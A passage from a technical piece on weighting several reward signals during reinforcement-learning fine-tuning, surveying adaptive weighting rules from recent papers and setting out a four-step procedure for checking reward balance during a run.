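*Deep GraphRAG* (2026), a paper on retrieving information from knowledge graphs, uses nearly the reverse rule. It fits a line to each reward's recent values and raises the weight of rewards that are growing slowly. This would give more weight to a test that the model never passes, but also to one it has mastered. The extra weight has no effect in groups where all the results are the same.

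*What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest image edits, takes a more cautious approach. It normalizes five rewards separately, fixes three of their coefficients, and adjusts the other two, for length and diversity, using smoothed batch averages. *GD²PO* (2026) addresses conflicts between rewards at the level of individual answers and prompts.

If an adaptive rule adjusts a coefficient according to an approval rate with a 31% error, much of the adjustment may be a response to noise. The rule may also move the policy toward a compromise that nobody chose, so the engineer still has to compare the result with the intended balance.

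### A checking procedure

An engineer can check the balance during a run in four steps:

1. **Log each reward's coverage and variance share.** Record how many answers have a real score, and calculate the statistics from those answers only. Compute the variance share within groups, both before normalization and from the advantages that the policy receives. A large gap between the two reveals the effect of the normalization.
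2. **Count zero-variance groups separately for each reward.** For a pass/fail reward with the same pass rate $p$ on every prompt, the expected fraction in groups of eight is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, or 85% at 2%. A fraction of 96% at the same overall rate would suggest that a few prompts supply all the successes.
3. **Measure the gradient share at intervals.** Compute each reward's gradient on the same answers, split the batch in half to remove the bias from noise, and use Adam's actual step as the direction. Lu and colleagues reduced the cost of their gradient calculations by using only the middle layers of the network.
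4. **Remove one reward in a short run.** Start from a saved checkpoint, train with and without the reward on the same prompts, and repeat with several random seeds. Compare the policies on held-out prompts, with fresh expert scores if possible.

When expert scores are few, logged values need to be averaged over many updates. If the expert reviews 5% of groups, each update uses 16 groups, and the approval rate is 2%, a reviewed group with an approved program appears only about once every eight updates. An average over 100 updates would include about twelve such groups.

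Taking out a reward for the removal run also changes the divisor. Keeping the divisor from the full blend isolates the reward's own contribution, while recomputing it shows what would happen if the engineer dropped the reward. If two graders mostly agree, a third run should remove both. It is best to do these runs early, while successes are still rare, and repeat them once the pass rate has changed substantially.
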